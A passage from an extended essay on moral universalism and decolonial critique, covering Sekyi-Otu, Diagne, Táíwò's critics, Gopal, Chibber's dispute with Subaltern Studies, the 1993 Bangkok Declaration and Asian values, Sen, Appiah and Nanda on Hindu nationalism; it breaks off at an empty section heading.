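Sekyi-Otu's argument shows what critics of empire have to assume, but it does not show that the assumption is true. Two villagers who argue over whether to banish a witch or forgive her both assume that witches exist, and both are wrong. A philosopher who thinks all moral claims are false could accept every step of Sekyi-Otu's argument.

In a reply to Liam Kruger, Sekyi-Otu says he meant only that people resort to universal language when they have to *justify* a moral claim. Kruger had read him, in *The Universal and Contingent Impossibility and Desirability of Ethics* (2019), as saying that everyone who talks about ethics speaks the same language. Both pieces appear in the same *Book Review Symposium*. Sekyi-Otu adds that the universal form of a claim guarantees nothing about its content. For example, "Every people should obey its conquerors" is also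 universal in form.

A critic of empire can avoid the argument in two ways. One is to stop calling conquest wrong and just fight it. That position is consistent, but hardly any decolonial writer holds it, and it gives bystanders no reason to side with the conquered. The other is to hold the conquerors to their own standards, as the 1792 letter from Saint-Domingue did when it reminded planters of their oath. This works against hypocrites, but not against a conqueror who sincerely believes that some peoples exist to serve others.

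Step 3 also has a gap, because a standard that binds both Belgians and Congolese might not bind everybody. The gap closes once the critic says why the standard binds them, since a reason such as "they are human" applies to everyone else too.

Sekyi-Otu's argument therefore refutes anyone who condemns empire while rejecting all universals. Critics who rely on universal claims themselves cannot dismiss an opponent's claim merely for being universal, though this is a common objection. The argument does not establish any particular right, so a defender of universalism still has to argue separately against slavery or torture.

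The argument also applies to disputes within a community. Sekyi-Otu asks whether relativists would use relativism to settle arguments among themselves about what is right. One of his examples, mentioned by Kruger, is a 2014 case in which an Ontario court upheld an Indigenous family's right to choose traditional healing over chemotherapy for an eleven-year-old girl with leukaemia. The girl later resumed chemotherapy, and in 2015 the judge added that the child's best interests remained paramount. Sekyi-Otu objects to the claims that outsiders may not discuss such cases and that insiders who disagree are repeating colonial opinions, but he does not offer a general solution.

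Oladipupo Oyeleye (2019), in the same symposium, notes how often Sekyi-Otu's book turns to Kant, Marx and Hegel despite being centred on Africa, and warns that nationalist readers will object. Sekyi-Otu answers that he wrote partly for the Western left, and that African ethical thought did not need Kant to make it universal. His answer is consistent with his theory, but Oyeleye has a point, because readers who suspect that universalism is a European import will want to see the argument made mainly from African materials.

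### Diagne's lateral universal

Souleymane Bachir Diagne, a Senegalese philosopher at Columbia University, accepts more of the decolonial critique. He distinguishes "universalism", one culture's habit of generalising from itself, from "the universal", which people have to look for together. Irikefe similarly describes the target of decolonial critics as "ethnocentric universalism", the disposition to measure everyone else's outlook by one's own. His examples include feminists who judge women's freedom elsewhere by whether women have stopped wearing veils.

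Diagne calls his alternative a lateral universal, a term he took from the French philosopher Maurice Merleau-Ponty. A lateral universal emerges as people move between cultures, above all by translating, whereas an "overarching" universal is supposed to stand above all cultures and provide the standard for judging them. Wiredu's translation of a European theory of truth into Akan is a good example, because each language served as a check on the other and neither was the final authority.

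Diagne also draws on an oath attributed to the hunters of medieval Mali, which declares that every life is a life. Its age is uncertain because scholars wrote it down from oral performers in the twentieth century. Whatever its age, a French reader can understand it in translation, compare it with the Declaration of 1789, and notice that it refers to lives where the French text refers to men and citizens.

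This approach answers the charge of imposition better than Sekyi-Otu's, because nobody has to accept a finished list of principles from someone else. But it has two weaknesses. First, agreement across languages does not make a principle right, since slaveholders could have understood one another in Portuguese, Arabic and English. Second, it depends on people wanting to translate. Emmanuel Levinas, another French philosopher, objected to Merleau-Ponty that something must lead a Frenchman to learn Chinese instead of declaring it barbarous and going to war. Diagne recognises that dialogue requires people to acknowledge one another as partners. That requirement applies to every participant in every culture, so his method begins with at least one universal that does not come from translation.

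### Whether anyone holds decolonisation2

Reviewers have objected less to Táíwò's rejection of decolonisation2 than to his choice of opponents. His main opponents are Wiredu and the Kenyan novelist Ngũgĩ wa Thiong'o, who urged African writers to use African languages. Hull replies that Wiredu never rejected an idea for being foreign, and that Táíwò admits this. Hull thinks the people who do reject ideas for that reason are in the decoloniality school, above all Walter Mignolo and the Zimbabwean historian Sabelo Ndlovu-Gatsheni. Táíwò says he is not discussing decoloniality, and he criticises Ndlovu-Gatsheni mostly in the endnotes.

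Nyamnjoh (2024) traces this to an insult in 2020, when Ndlovu-Gatsheni named Táíwò as an example of African scholars "enchanted by Euro-modernity". Nyamnjoh thinks that decolonisation2 is "no strawman" but is only one of several kinds of intellectual decolonisation, and that Táíwò should have called his book *Against Decolonisation2*. Hull adds that Táíwò practises intellectual decolonisation himself when he attacks the customs that colonial officials froze or invented. Thomas Meagher makes the same point in the Blog of the APA's *For Modernity*, arguing that Táíwò supports decolonising if it means removing whatever colonial inheritance obstructs modernity.

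Táíwò's harshest critic is Cetshwayo Mabhena, who complains in The Sunday News, a Zimbabwean newspaper, that Táíwò's definition cites no decolonial philosopher who wants to remove every trace of the colonial past. Táíwò does quote people who come close. Serequeberhan asks how Africans can "purge the colonial residue", and John Ayotunde Isola Bewaji says his fellow Yoruba have nothing to learn from Western modernity, which he blames for people preferring pets to relatives. African Arguments' *Is it time to abandon decolonisation?* reports the claim that Africans should renounce "English" names. But Serequeberhan wants to purge only the residue "that still controls" the present, which is much less than every trace. Irikefe's complaint about names is also more reasonable. His objection is to unequal treatment, because churches give African converts European names and would never do the reverse.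 It doesn't require adults to give up the European names they already have.

Ndlovu-Gatsheni's more recent work doesn't fit the definition either. In his essay for the 2025 collection he edited with Mignolo, he defines "epistemic freedom" as the right to think, theorise and develop methods from where one is, "unencumbered by Eurocentrism". He also holds that all knowledge is partial because it comes from somewhere, a view he links to the work of the Portuguese sociologist Boaventura de Sousa Santos. For other points he draws on the American sociologist Immanuel Wallerstein. These borrowings show that he is not purging foreign ideas. But he calls epistemic freedom a precondition for every other freedom. Táíwò has good grounds to dispute that, since Ghana and India won self-government without first freeing themselves from European theories.

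Táíwò's arguments therefore succeed against a view that some scholars hold and others slip into, but they do not refute the more careful versions. He does not appear to have answered his reviewers in print. In the book he complains that decolonisers never respond to people like him, but then says he would not know how to persuade them, and quotes a Yoruba saying that the sky is big enough for all birds. His complaint would be more convincing if he had argued with Ndlovu-Gatsheni in the main text.

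### Gopal on arrested decolonisation

The most substantial recent reply comes from the literary scholar Priyamvada Gopal, who spoke at a symposium in Nigeria for her former teacher, the critic Biodun Jeyifo. In *Who's Afraid of Decolonisation?*, Gopal (2026) sympathises with Táíwò's exasperation and agrees that the word "decolonisation" can become an excuse for perpetual victimhood, but she says she is "For Decolonisation". She takes from Jeyifo the idea of arrested decolonisation, a process that began with independence but which others then diverted. New governments often kept the colonial police, army and legal system and used them against their own people, and a small minority continued to profit from land and labour.

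Gopal and Táíwò disagree about Fanon. Táíwò writes that once a country has its own flag and government, talk of continuing colonisation would not satisfy Fanon, Nkrumah or Amílcar Cabral, who led the independence struggle in Guinea-Bissau. Gopal doubts this in Fanon's case, because Fanon warned that local elites would take over the colonisers' privileges. Her reading fits what Fanon wanted independence to achieve, but his warning also supports Táíwò's emphasis on African rulers' responsibility for what followed. Nkrumah supports each of them in part. Like Gopal, he thought foreign economic control survived independence, but he gave it a separate name, neo-colonialism. Táíwò accepts that neo-colonialism was a serious obstacle and objects only to equating it with colonial rule.

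Gopal also discusses Palestine, which she regards as a case of settler colonialism that took hold just as formal empires were ending elsewhere. Táíwò's term decolonisation1 can cover this case, since a people without self-government still needs it. Her wider claim that decolonisation means remaking the whole world expands the term in a way he objects to.

Much of their dispute is about who is responsible for colonial laws that outlived the empire. India kept Britain's sedition law of 1870 on its books until 2024. Gopal would call this arrested decolonisation, and the law's origin helps to explain why it gave the government so much power over critics. Táíwò would point out that Indian parliaments had more than seventy years to repeal it. By his third question, the law lasted because successive governments found it useful, and calling it colonial would understate their responsibility. Nkrumah's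 detention law of 1958 supports Táíwò more clearly, because Ghana's own parliament passed it after independence.

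## Chibber's Marxist case against Subaltern Studies

Gopal and Táíwò disagree about how much colonial rule still explains in countries that have long been independent. Historians of India have had a similar argument about capitalism and whether concepts that Marxists first developed for Europe also explain what happened in Bengal. Their dispute is about explanatory universalism and bears on rights only indirectly.

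The sceptics belonged to Subaltern Studies, a group that Ranajit Guha founded around 1980. They took the word "subaltern", meaning someone of subordinate rank, from the Italian Marxist Antonio Gramsci. Guha complained that historians had described Indian independence as the work of British officials and Indian politicians, and had ignored what peasants and workers did for themselves. Vivek Chibber (2013), in *Postcolonial Theory and the Specter of Capital*, attacks a central claim by each of three members:

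- Guha argued that capitalists failed to remake India as they had remade Europe.
- Dipesh Chakrabarty argued that abstract categories such as capital miss local ways of life.
- Partha Chatterjee argued that peasants rebelled out of loyalty to their community and not out of self-interest.

Chibber, a Marxist sociologist at New York University, answers with what he calls two universalisms. The first concerns capital. Wherever people depend on markets, firms have to compete, so their owners try to expand and to get more work for less money. The second concerns labour. People everywhere need food, health and physical safety, so they have a reason to resist when employers threaten these things. In *Capitalism, Class and Universalism* (2014) he adds that he claims only that economies and protests respond to the same pressures, and that they will still differ from country to country.

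### Guha on capitalists in Europe and India

Guha's *Dominance without Hegemony* (1997) compares the European bourgeoisie with Indian capitalists under colonial rule. In England in 1648 and France in 1789, he writes, the rising bourgeoisie overthrew the feudal order and could speak for all of society because other classes accepted its leadership. Gramsci called such leadership hegemony, which rests more on consent than on force. In India, colonial rule left capitalists little room to expand their industries. They had few concessions to offer workers and peasants, so they relied on discipline instead of persuasion. The politics of the elite and the politics of the poor therefore remained separate, and Guha thought this made modern India different in kind from modern Europe.

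Chibber replies that Guha was wrong about Europe. English and French capitalists wanted political rights for themselves and generally resisted extending them to others. Workers and peasants won those rights later, through struggles that lasted generations. India looks much less unusual by this comparison. All adult Indians could vote in the first general election after independence, in 1951–52, whereas most Englishmen still could not vote two centuries after 1648.

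The book divided its readers. Ho-fung Hung, in his *Introduction* to a 2014 symposium, called it "a bomb", and two contributors supported Chibber on this point. The historian Bruce Cumings thought capitalists had behaved in much the same way when South Korea and Taiwan became democracies. The sociologist George Steinmetz was reminded of an old theory that Germany took a "special path" to Nazism because its middle class was too weak to establish liberal democracy. Later historians showed that this theory's supporters had measured Germany against an idealised Britain and France, which is the same ideal Guha used to measure India.

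### Whether Chibber misread Guha

Chatterjee debated Chibber in New York in April 2013 and defended Guha on three grounds. He said that Guha made no claims about the European revolutions and was criticising only how historians wrote about colonial India. He also said that by "bourgeoisie" Guha meant the middle-class leaders of the Indian National Congress, the main nationalist party, and that Guha's point of comparison was mid-twentieth-century Britain. In *Subaltern Studies Revisited*, Chibber (2014) rejects all three defences and accuses Chatterjee of trying to dupe his readers.

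The quotations support Chibber, though his tone is needlessly harsh. Guha calls the industrialist G. D. Birla a representative of "the most advanced section of the Indian bourgeoisie" and treats the working class as that bourgeoisie's natural opponent, a description that would fit lawyers and civil servants poorly. Chibber could find no reference in the book to Britain in the 1940s. The passage he relies on most is weaker evidence for Guha's view of the European revolutions than he thinks. Guha says there that liberal historians *presumed* that capital had triumphed in India as it had in England and France, and a reader could take the European triumphs as part of what those historians presumed. But elsewhere Guha writes in his own voice of the Indian bourgeoisie's "failure to measure up to the heroism of the European bourgeoisie", which plainly shows that he believed in that heroism.

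Chattopadhyaya, in *Author's Roundtable*, agrees with Chatterjee that Guha's criticism of liberal historians did not depend on the accuracy of his European history. This is a better defence, and it holds for part of Guha's argument. British officials governed India largely by force, whatever had happened in England in 1648, and historians who presented their rule as liberal government by consent were wrong. But Guha's explanation of India's divided politics does depend on the comparison with Europe, because he blames the weakness of Indian capitalists. If stronger capitalists did not unite rich and poor in Europe either, the explanation fails.

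The political theorist Aditya Nigam, in a discussion on Kafila's *Partha Chatterjee on Subaltern Studies, Marxism and Vivek Chibber* (2013), says both Chatterjee and Chibber left out Gramsci's use of the term "passive revolution" for Italy, where the bourgeoisie lacked popular support and made changes from above. Nigam thinks Guha took his idea from Gramsci. But if Italy also had a weak bourgeoisie, that weakness can hardly distinguish Asia from Europe.

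The literary theorist Gayatri Spivak objected to marking Guha right or wrong. Christopher Taylor, a scholar of the Caribbean, explains in *Postcolonial Studies and the Specter of Misplaced Polemics against Postcolonial Theory* (2018) that people in the humanities do not usually try to verify or falsify theory, whereas Chibber said he was writing for "empirical disciplines". But Guha was a historian making statements about 1648 and 1789, and readers may ask whether they are true. Spivak had a stronger point when she told Chibber to read more of Guha. He had complained that Guha paid little attention to the landed classes, though Guha's first book was about landed property in Bengal.

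### Chakrabarty and the jute mills

In *Provincializing Europe* (2000), Chakrabarty agrees that capitalism has spread around the world but denies that it has become universal, because no society has ever organised the whole of life around profit. He distinguishes History 1, the history of capital, from History 2, which covers everything that follows its own course, such as worship and kinship. He argues that Marxists who attend only to History 1 treat every country's history as a variation on Europe's and assume they already know how it will end.

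One of Chakrabarty's main examples is Marx's concept of abstract labour. A weaver and a miner do very different things, but once both sell their products, the market compares their work by a single measure, which shows up in prices. Chakrabarty thinks historians who rely on this concept lose sight of what work means to those who do it, such as factory workers who hold a yearly festival to worship their tools.

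Chibber answers that the concept does not require workers to become alike. An employer who takes twice as long as his rivals to make the same sack will lose money, whatever his workers believe about their tools. Marx expected capitalists to replace laws and customs with ones suited to their rule, and Chibber observes that plenty of old customs already suit it. Employers can use caste or religion to divide a workforce and pay some workers less, often deepening these divisions. Robin's *In the new issue of Jacobin…* quotes an interview in which Chibber parodies his opponents as saying that Marxism must fail where workers pray on the job and capitalists consult astrologers.

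The two views can be compared using the mills on the Hooghly river near Calcutta, which spun and wove jute into sacking for the world market. They employed some 300,000 people in the 1920s, many of them migrants from villages hundreds of miles away. In *Rethinking Working-Class History* (1989), Chakrabarty described how the workers kept their village ties and religious identities, and how managers controlled them with physical force. The workers went on strike in large numbers, but their unions stayed weak, which Chakrabarty attributed to a culture of hierarchy in which workers treated union leaders as masters. He concluded that capitalism had not turned them into the free and equal individuals of Marx's theory.

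Chibber accepts these facts and says they are just what a profit-seeking employer might produce. A historian would expect different things under the two views when conditions change.

| | On Chakrabarty's view | On Chibber's view |
|---|---|---|
| Village ties | Workers keep them because of what the village means to them, even when mill jobs are secure | Workers keep them as insurance, and the ties weaken when jobs become secure |
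| Managers' violence | It reflects shared ideas of authority and continues even when it costs money | Owners give it up when it stops paying |
| Caste and religion | Workers put them first when they conflict with better pay | Workers of different castes and religions strike together over pay and hours |

The mills' general strikes in 1929 and 1937, the first over longer working hours, fit Chibber's view. But mill workers had also taken part in riots between Hindus and Muslims in the 1890s, which fit Chakrabarty's view better. Workers' ties to their villages don't alone show which view is right, since a worker without a pension had good reason to keep a foothold at home, however he felt about the place.

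Chatterjee added that Brahmins in the mills, members of the highest caste, demanded more than the average wage because of their status. He took this to show that abstract labour had not become the common measure of work in Bengal. Chibber replies that Chakrabarty never connected wages with abstract labour, that Chatterjee does not say whether the Brahmins got the money, and that Marx's theory allows for unequal wages. A contributor to the discussion on Kafila raised a bigger difficulty, that a white worker in the United States might demand higher pay than a Black one. By Chatterjee's reasoning, capitalism would then never have become universal in America either. Nigam readily accepts this and calls abstract labour a fiction in Europe too. He can then keep Chakrabarty's doubts about the concept, but he has to give up the contrast between India and the West.

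Chibber's view has the opposite weakness, because it can accommodate almost any evidence. Steinmetz asks him what would be incompatible with capitalism if village ties, prayer, caste and beatings are not. Steinmetz's own answer is that colonial governments from British Tanganyika to German Polynesia sometimes used indirect rule, which Táíwò also criticises, to keep people out of the labour market altogether, and so limited the spread of capitalism. These cases count against Chibber's first universalism, at least as a claim about every colony. But they give Chakrabarty little support, because imperial policy did more than local culture to hold capitalism back.

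Taylor (2013), in *Not Even Marxist*, uses Marx against Chibber. Marx distinguished between capitalists who take over an existing way of working and extract more from it (formal subsumption) and those who reorganise the work (real subsumption). Taylor has studied the accounts of colonial planters who wanted to run their estates as modern businesses but could not, because they learned what a crop was worth only months later, after it had sold in London or Glasgow. He concludes that capitalism is "globalization without universalization". The planters' case shows that capitalists in different parts of the world could not all calculate in the same way. But the planters still depended on the London price, and that dependence on the market is what Chibber means by universal.

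### Community and interest

In his studies of rural Bengal, Chatterjee contrasted the "bourgeois consciousness" of individuals who pursue their interests with a "peasant consciousness" of duty to the community. Chibber says that Chatterjee's own evidence shows peasants looking after their individual interests throughout, and that their sense of duty grew out of real dependence on one another. He also finds the contrast insulting because it revives the colonial idea that people in the West reason as individuals while those in the East obey as communities. Nazar, in *Vivek Chibber's Two Universalisms*, thinks this is one of the most ambitious parts of the book. As she reads him, Chibber says only that people shaped by a culture can still reflect on its rules, especially when their loyalties conflict.

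Chatterjee replied that he had never denied that peasants understood their economic interests. He meant that community, not interest, motivated them when they joined political movements. Richer landholders called *jotedars* often led these movements. Chibber answers that if a smallholder knows a jotedar charges him too much rent and follows him into politics anyway, either he does so because he needs the jotedar's resources, and is acting from interest after all, or he has somehow forgotten about the rent.

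The dilemma leaves out a third possibility. The smallholder may remember the rent but care more about something else, such as his religion or his good name. Many Europeans who volunteered for the First World War did the same, so Chatterjee could keep this point only by giving up the idea that it separates India from the West. Steinmetz, who considers this the one weak part of Chibber's book, similarly argues that any irrationality in the Indian peasant also exists in Europe, as Freud found among his patients in Vienna, and that Chibber could defend everything he says about capitalism without treating people as rational machines.

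Interests also do not turn into resistance by themselves. A weaver who stays at his loom during a strike keeps his wages and still benefits if the strikers win. He will join them only if he trusts the others to keep striking. Chibber cites anthropological research finding that people in many cultures will cooperate as long as they do not feel taken advantage of. Ties of village, caste or religion can create that trust, or limit it to members of the same group. Martinez, in *The "Universal" After Subaltern Studies*, objects that Chibber treats political consciousness as if it were already part of human psychology, when Gramsci was trying to explain why people so often act against their economic interests. She prefers Susan Buck-Morss's work on Haiti, which describes Vodou as a way for enslaved people from rival groups to build solidarity. On that account, a local religion, which Chakrabarty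 would place in History 2, helped people act on an interest they shared.

Taylor doubts that everyone shares one set of bodily interests. He suspects that Chibber's universal worker resembles a healthy white man, and argues that race, gender and disability create distinct needs. But a pregnant weaver needs lighter work to protect her health, so her need is an instance of the general interest Chibber has in mind. Taylor's other objection is stronger. In many peasant economies the household, not the individual, decides what to grow and whom to support. "The peasant's interest" may therefore mean the family's, in which case historians need to find out who in the family decided what that interest was.

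### Three historians and postcolonial theory

Chibber's book is titled as a critique of postcolonial theory, but by Taylor's count 85 per cent of its citations come from three books. Steinmetz notes that it barely mentions Said, Spivak or Bhabha, and thinks it should have had "Subaltern School of History" in its title. Carr (2014), in *Review of Vivek Chibber's Postcolonial Theory and the Specter of Capital*, quotes Chibber as saying he chose Subaltern Studies because it is "the most illustrious representative of postcolonial studies" in scholarship on the Global South. That could justify starting with the group, and a criticism of it also applies to anyone who makes the same argument. Many postcolonial writers share Chakrabarty's suspicion of universal categories, but far fewer take a position on English capitalists in 1648, so Chibber's criticisms on that point apply less widely.

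Chibber's omission of anticolonial Marxists matters more. Taylor lists C. L. R. James, Frantz Fanon, Kwame Nkrumah and Amílcar Cabral among the thinkers postcolonial scholars have claimed as their own. Chibber excludes them because he thinks the field has rejected their socialism. James had credited the enslaved people of Saint-Domingue with the role Chibber gives to European workers, but Chibber does not cite him.

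In his 2014 essay, Chibber also counts Aníbal Quijano and Walter Mignolo as postcolonial theorists who attack materialism. This fits Mignolo better than Quijano, whose account of how capitalism divided labour by race is itself a universal claim about capital. Quijano's account is close to Chibber's own view that capitalists use and deepen differences between people. Quijano helped found decolonial thought and could have agreed with a good part of Chibber's case, so the case doesn't refute decolonial thought as a whole.

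Chibber may also exaggerate the influence of his opponents. According to the introduction to his Jacobin interview, *How Does the Subaltern Speak?* (2013), postcolonial theory has largely displaced Marxism among intellectuals studying relations between the West and the rest of the world. Taylor searched the American Journal of Sociology from 1985 onwards and found 1,311 essays containing the word "capitalism", 138 containing "postcolonial" and 41 containing "subaltern". In Critical Inquiry, a humanities journal, the figures were 472, 212 and 81. Taylor admits this is a crude test, but it suggests postcolonial theory had much more influence in literature departments than in sociology, Chibber's own discipline.

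### From interests to rights

Chibber offers his two universalisms as a defence of the Enlightenment, but they are claims about what people do and why. To derive a right from them, he would need the following argument.

1. People everywhere have an interest in food, health and physical safety.
2. They tend to resist when employers or landlords threaten these things.
3. An interest this important places everyone else under a duty not to threaten it.
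4. Everyone therefore has a right against such threats.

Chibber argues for the first two steps, but the third is a moral claim that evidence about Bengal cannot establish. A mill owner could accept that his workers want to stay healthy, correctly predict that they will strike, and respond by hiring guards. He has interests too, so having an interest cannot settle who owes what to whom. Wiredu's argument from communication also stopped short of the moral claim. The distinction between "is" and "ought", which Nazar mentions when she discusses the critics of liberalism, applies equally to Chibber.

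The missing step matters most when poor people's interests conflict. Martinez describes the large dams that Jawaharlal Nehru's government built after India's independence. They were meant to supply water and power, but they drove many villagers from their homes, and Nehru came to worry about a "disease of giganticism". Chibber's second universalism predicts that the villagers will resist, as they did, but also that farmers who need water will want the dam. To decide whether the government may flood a village, and what it then owes the villagers, someone has to say how much each person's interest counts.

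Marx would not have used a human right as the third step. In his essay "On the Jewish Question" he dismissed the rights of man as the rights of egoistic individuals cut off from their community, which is one reason Taylor objects to Chibber's placing Marxism within the Enlightenment.

The first step gives some help to defenders of rights. Critics often say that human rights express European values, but a right to food or to safety at work is hard to call European if hunger and crushed hands are bad for people everywhere. Yet these rights would hold even if Chatterjee were correct about what motivated the peasants of Bengal. A smallholder who would risk his harvest to defend a shrine is still wronged when a landlord seizes the harvest. He may also have a right to worship at the shrine, which Chibber's list of bodily needs does not cover.

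## Governments that reject universal rights as Western

In 1950 Britain, France and Belgium cited differences between peoples as a reason not to extend the human rights covenant to their colonies. By the early 1990s several independent Asian governments made a similar argument about their own citizens. They held that civil and political rights, such as free speech, reflected Western individualism, and that "Asian values" gave more weight to family, order and community.

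### The Bangkok meetings of 1993

In the spring of 1993, 34 governments from Asia and the Pacific met in Bangkok to prepare for a UN conference on human rights in Vienna that June. The United Nations' *Bangkok Declaration* (1993), which they adopted there, accepts that human rights are "universal in nature" and does not mention Asian values, but it adds that everyone should bear in mind "national and regional particularities". It also opposes interference in a country's internal affairs and the use of human rights as a condition for aid.

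In *Report on the Bangkok Preparatory Meetings*, written for an Australian aid council, Pat Walsh (1993) called the document "more a manifesto about states rights than human rights". The paragraphs on self-determination support his description, since they limit the right to peoples under colonial rule or foreign occupation and forbid its use against a state's territorial integrity. Walsh explains that the governments had Palestine in mind and did not mean to encourage Tibet or East Timor, which Indonesia had invaded in 1975. Asian diplomats had helped to make self-determination a universal right, and their successors were now restricting it where it threatened their own states. The governments' complaint about double standards was fairer, since Western governments had sold Indonesia weapons throughout the occupation.

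Indonesia's delegate, S. Wiryono, gave the best argument for putting development first. He asked how people can express opinions freely if they are illiterate, or enjoy a right to property if they live in poverty. His argument supports teaching people to read, but it doesn't justify jailing literate people for their opinions.

About 240 people from 110 Asian and Pacific non-governmental organisations met in Bangkok just before the governments did. They declared that universal standards "are rooted in many cultures", and that respect for cultural differences does not excuse practices that violate rights, including women's rights. They also argued that poor people need political rights to improve their economic position, because workers cannot bargain for higher pay without the right to form a union. Cecilia Jimenez, a Filipino activist, accused governments of restricting unions in the name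 of development.

The Independent reported that Thailand's prime minister, Chuan Leekpai, told the governments that changes in human rights practice "must emerge primarily from within". The NGOs were trying to bring about change from within, but the governments gave each of them only five minutes to speak. Nobody had elected the NGOs, so they could not claim to speak for Asia either, but their declaration shows that Asians disagreed with one another about rights. The governments also disagreed among themselves. Japan, the world's largest aid donor, denied that criticism of grave abuses was interference and said its own aid would depend on respect for human rights.

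### Lee Kuan Yew on order and freedom

Lee Kuan Yew, prime minister of Singapore from 1959 to 1990, gave the best-known defence of Asian values in "Culture Is Destiny", a 1994 interview with the journal *Foreign Affairs*. He admired much about the United States but was appalled by its guns, drugs and violent crime. He thought Americans had extended the individual's right to behave as he pleases at the expense of an orderly society. He said that East Asians want a well-ordered society so that everyone can enjoy their freedom, and that they rely on families to do things that governments do badly.

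1. East Asians value order and family more than an individual's freedom to do as he likes.
2. A government should follow the values of its own people.
3. Western civil and political liberties put the individual first.
4. East Asian governments may therefore restrict those liberties.

Premise 2 applies to every government, so Lee himself relied on a universal claim. Premise 1 concerns what millions of people want, and the obvious way to check it is through a free press and fair elections, which are among the liberties in dispute. Singapore held regular elections, but Lee and his colleagues won defamation suits that bankrupted some of their opponents.

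Kim Dae-jung, a South Korean opposition leader whom a military court had sentenced to death in 1980, replied in the same journal later in 1994. He pointed out that the Confucian philosopher Mencius had taught that the people could remove a bad king, and he blamed authoritarian rulers, not Asian culture, for the lack of democracy. South Koreans elected him president three years later.

### Sen on Asian traditions

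In *Human Rights and Asian Values*, the Indian economist and philosopher Amartya Sen (1997) first answers Lee's claim that authoritarian government brings economic growth. South Korea, Singapore and China had grown quickly, but so had democratic Botswana, and statistical studies found no clear relation between growth and political rights. Economists understood fairly well what had helped East Asia grow, including schooling, land reform and access to world markets, and none of these requires a dictatorship. Sen adds that no independent democracy with a relatively free press has ever had a substantial famine, because voters and journalists force the government to act. In China, by contrast, between 23 and 30 million people died in the famine of 1958–61. This is a powerful argument against Chinese restrictions on the press, but a weaker one against Singapore's, because Singapore was a prosperous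 trading city in little danger of famine.

Sen then asks whether Asian traditions really lack the idea of freedom. He divides the modern idea that everyone is entitled to liberty into two parts:

- freedom is valuable for those who count
- everyone counts

Aristotle argued for personal freedom but excluded women and slaves from it. Kautilya, an Indian minister of about the same period, also protected the freedom of the upper classes and accepted slavery. Neither held the modern idea of freedom for everyone, which Sen thinks nobody held before the Enlightenment. People who call liberty an ancient Western value are picking out its early elements in Europe and ignoring similar ones in Asia.

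Sen's best example of tolerance for everyone is Ashoka, who ruled most of India in the third century BC. After a bloody war of conquest, Ashoka became a Buddhist and had inscriptions carved in stone urging people to honour one another's sects. In the 1590s, while the Inquisition was active in Europe, the Mughal emperor Akbar decreed that anyone could follow the religion they chose. Sen does not present Akbar as a liberal, and mentions that he ordered officials to return a Hindu woman to her father if she had left to be with a Muslim lover. Confucius was not a democrat either, but when asked how to serve a prince, he advised telling the truth even if it gave offence.

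These examples refute the claim that Asians have always preferred obedience, but they are weaker evidence of a tradition of rights, which people can demand even from a ruler who would prefer to refuse them. Ashoka and Akbar granted tolerance as emperors, and a later emperor could withdraw it, as Aurangzeb partly did. Ashoka also warned the forest peoples that he still had the power to punish them, in the same edict in which he regretted the war.

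Sen concludes that liberty matters for its own sake and for what it helps people achieve, so his case does not depend on these precedents. An Asian prisoner would have just as strong a claim not to be tortured even if no Asian had ever praised tolerance. Rejecting that claim because Western leaders support it would be a genetic argument.

Lee also used resentment of Western power to support his position, once declaring that Singapore was "not a client state of America". Sen agrees that it is not, but asks what this has to do with the liberties of Singaporeans. The people whose rights were in dispute were Asians, and their own governments were restricting those rights. Sen also thinks Western governments had done little to promote rights in Asia, since they usually put trade first.

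### Appiah on disagreement over values

Sen shows that cultures contain disagreement but says less about how people with different values should deal with one another. Kwame Anthony Appiah, a philosopher who grew up mainly in Ghana and teaches in New York, addresses this question in *Cosmopolitanism* (2006). He combines the usual cosmopolitan concern for every human being with an interest in other people's particular lives and customs. These aims can conflict, and Appiah describes cosmopolitanism as a challenge rather than a solution.

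Appiah describes several ways people disagree about values. They may lack a common term, as when an Akan speaker refers to a taboo that has no English equivalent. They may share a word such as "cruelty" but apply it to different acts. Or they may share a value but give it different weight. Lee and his critics both valued order and freedom, and disagreed mostly about how much weight to give each. American voters argue similarly about police powers, so the dispute can be explained without appealing to Asian culture.

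People can agree about what to do without agreeing why, as the drafters of the Universal Declaration did when they did not say where human dignity comes from. Appiah doubts that arguments over principles change many minds. He thinks people more often come to accept a new practice by getting used to it and to the people who follow it.

In *The Honor Code* (2010), Appiah examines the end of Chinese foot-binding, which lasted for about a thousand years and then collapsed within a few decades around 1900. The arguments against it were old, but in his account the practice collapsed because educated Chinese came to see it as a national embarrassment. Families joined societies whose members promised not to bind their daughters' feet or let their sons marry women with bound feet. A decolonial critic could reply that the embarrassment owed a lot to Western power and missionaries, and Appiah acknowledges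 their influence. But the reformers were Chinese people criticising a Chinese custom, and girls who could now walk without pain benefited, whatever had prompted the change.

Appiah thinks cultures matter because they matter to people, so a custom deserves respect only as long as people are free to give it up. A government that punishes those who abandon a custom cannot defend itself by appealing to respect for difference. His approach relies on patient conversation, which works less well when people cannot speak safely, because it then favours whoever is already in charge. He accepts that some wrongs, such as genocide, call for more than conversation, but says little about who should act and when.

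### Nanda on Hindu nationalism

More recently, India's government has used anti-colonial language against some of its own citizens. Hindu nationalists believe India is essentially a Hindu nation. Their main organisation, the Rashtriya Swayamsevak Sangh (RSS), dates from 1925, and the allied Bharatiya Janata Party (BJP) has governed India under Narendra Modi since 2014. New Lines Magazine's *How Hindu Nationalists Redefined Decolonization in India* reports that Modi has asked Indians to vow to remove all traces of a colonial mindset. He has also spoken of 1,200 years of slavery. That figure includes centuries of rule by Muslim dynasties, so it makes Indian Muslims look like the heirs of an occupying power. In January 2024 Modi opened a temple at Ayodhya on the site of a mosque that a Hindu crowd had torn down in 1992. Janata Weekly's *Decolonisation and Its Discontents* records that his defence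 minister called the temple a symbol of India's decolonisation.

In *Decolonising Ourselves Into a Hindu Rashtra* (2025), an extract from her book *Postcolonial Theory and the Making of Hindu Nationalism*, the historian of science Meera Nanda holds left-wing scholars partly responsible for the vocabulary Hindu nationalists now use. She argues that postcolonial writers spent decades describing secularism, science and individual rights as European impositions. In *India's Conservative Revolution*, she describes a lecture in which the RSS politician Rakesh Sinha called Dipesh Chakrabarty a true nationalist and told his audience to learn from such scholars, just as the god Rama had sought wisdom from a demon king.

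Nanda compares these scholars to the "conservative revolutionaries" of Weimar Germany, who attacked liberal democracy as foreign to German tradition and helped prepare the way for the Nazis. She argues that postcolonial theory "enabled the fire to spread" because it deprived the left of a principled criticism of Hindu nationalism. She does not claim that the theory caused Hindu nationalism, which she says needed no help from the left.

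### What critics say of Nanda's causal claim

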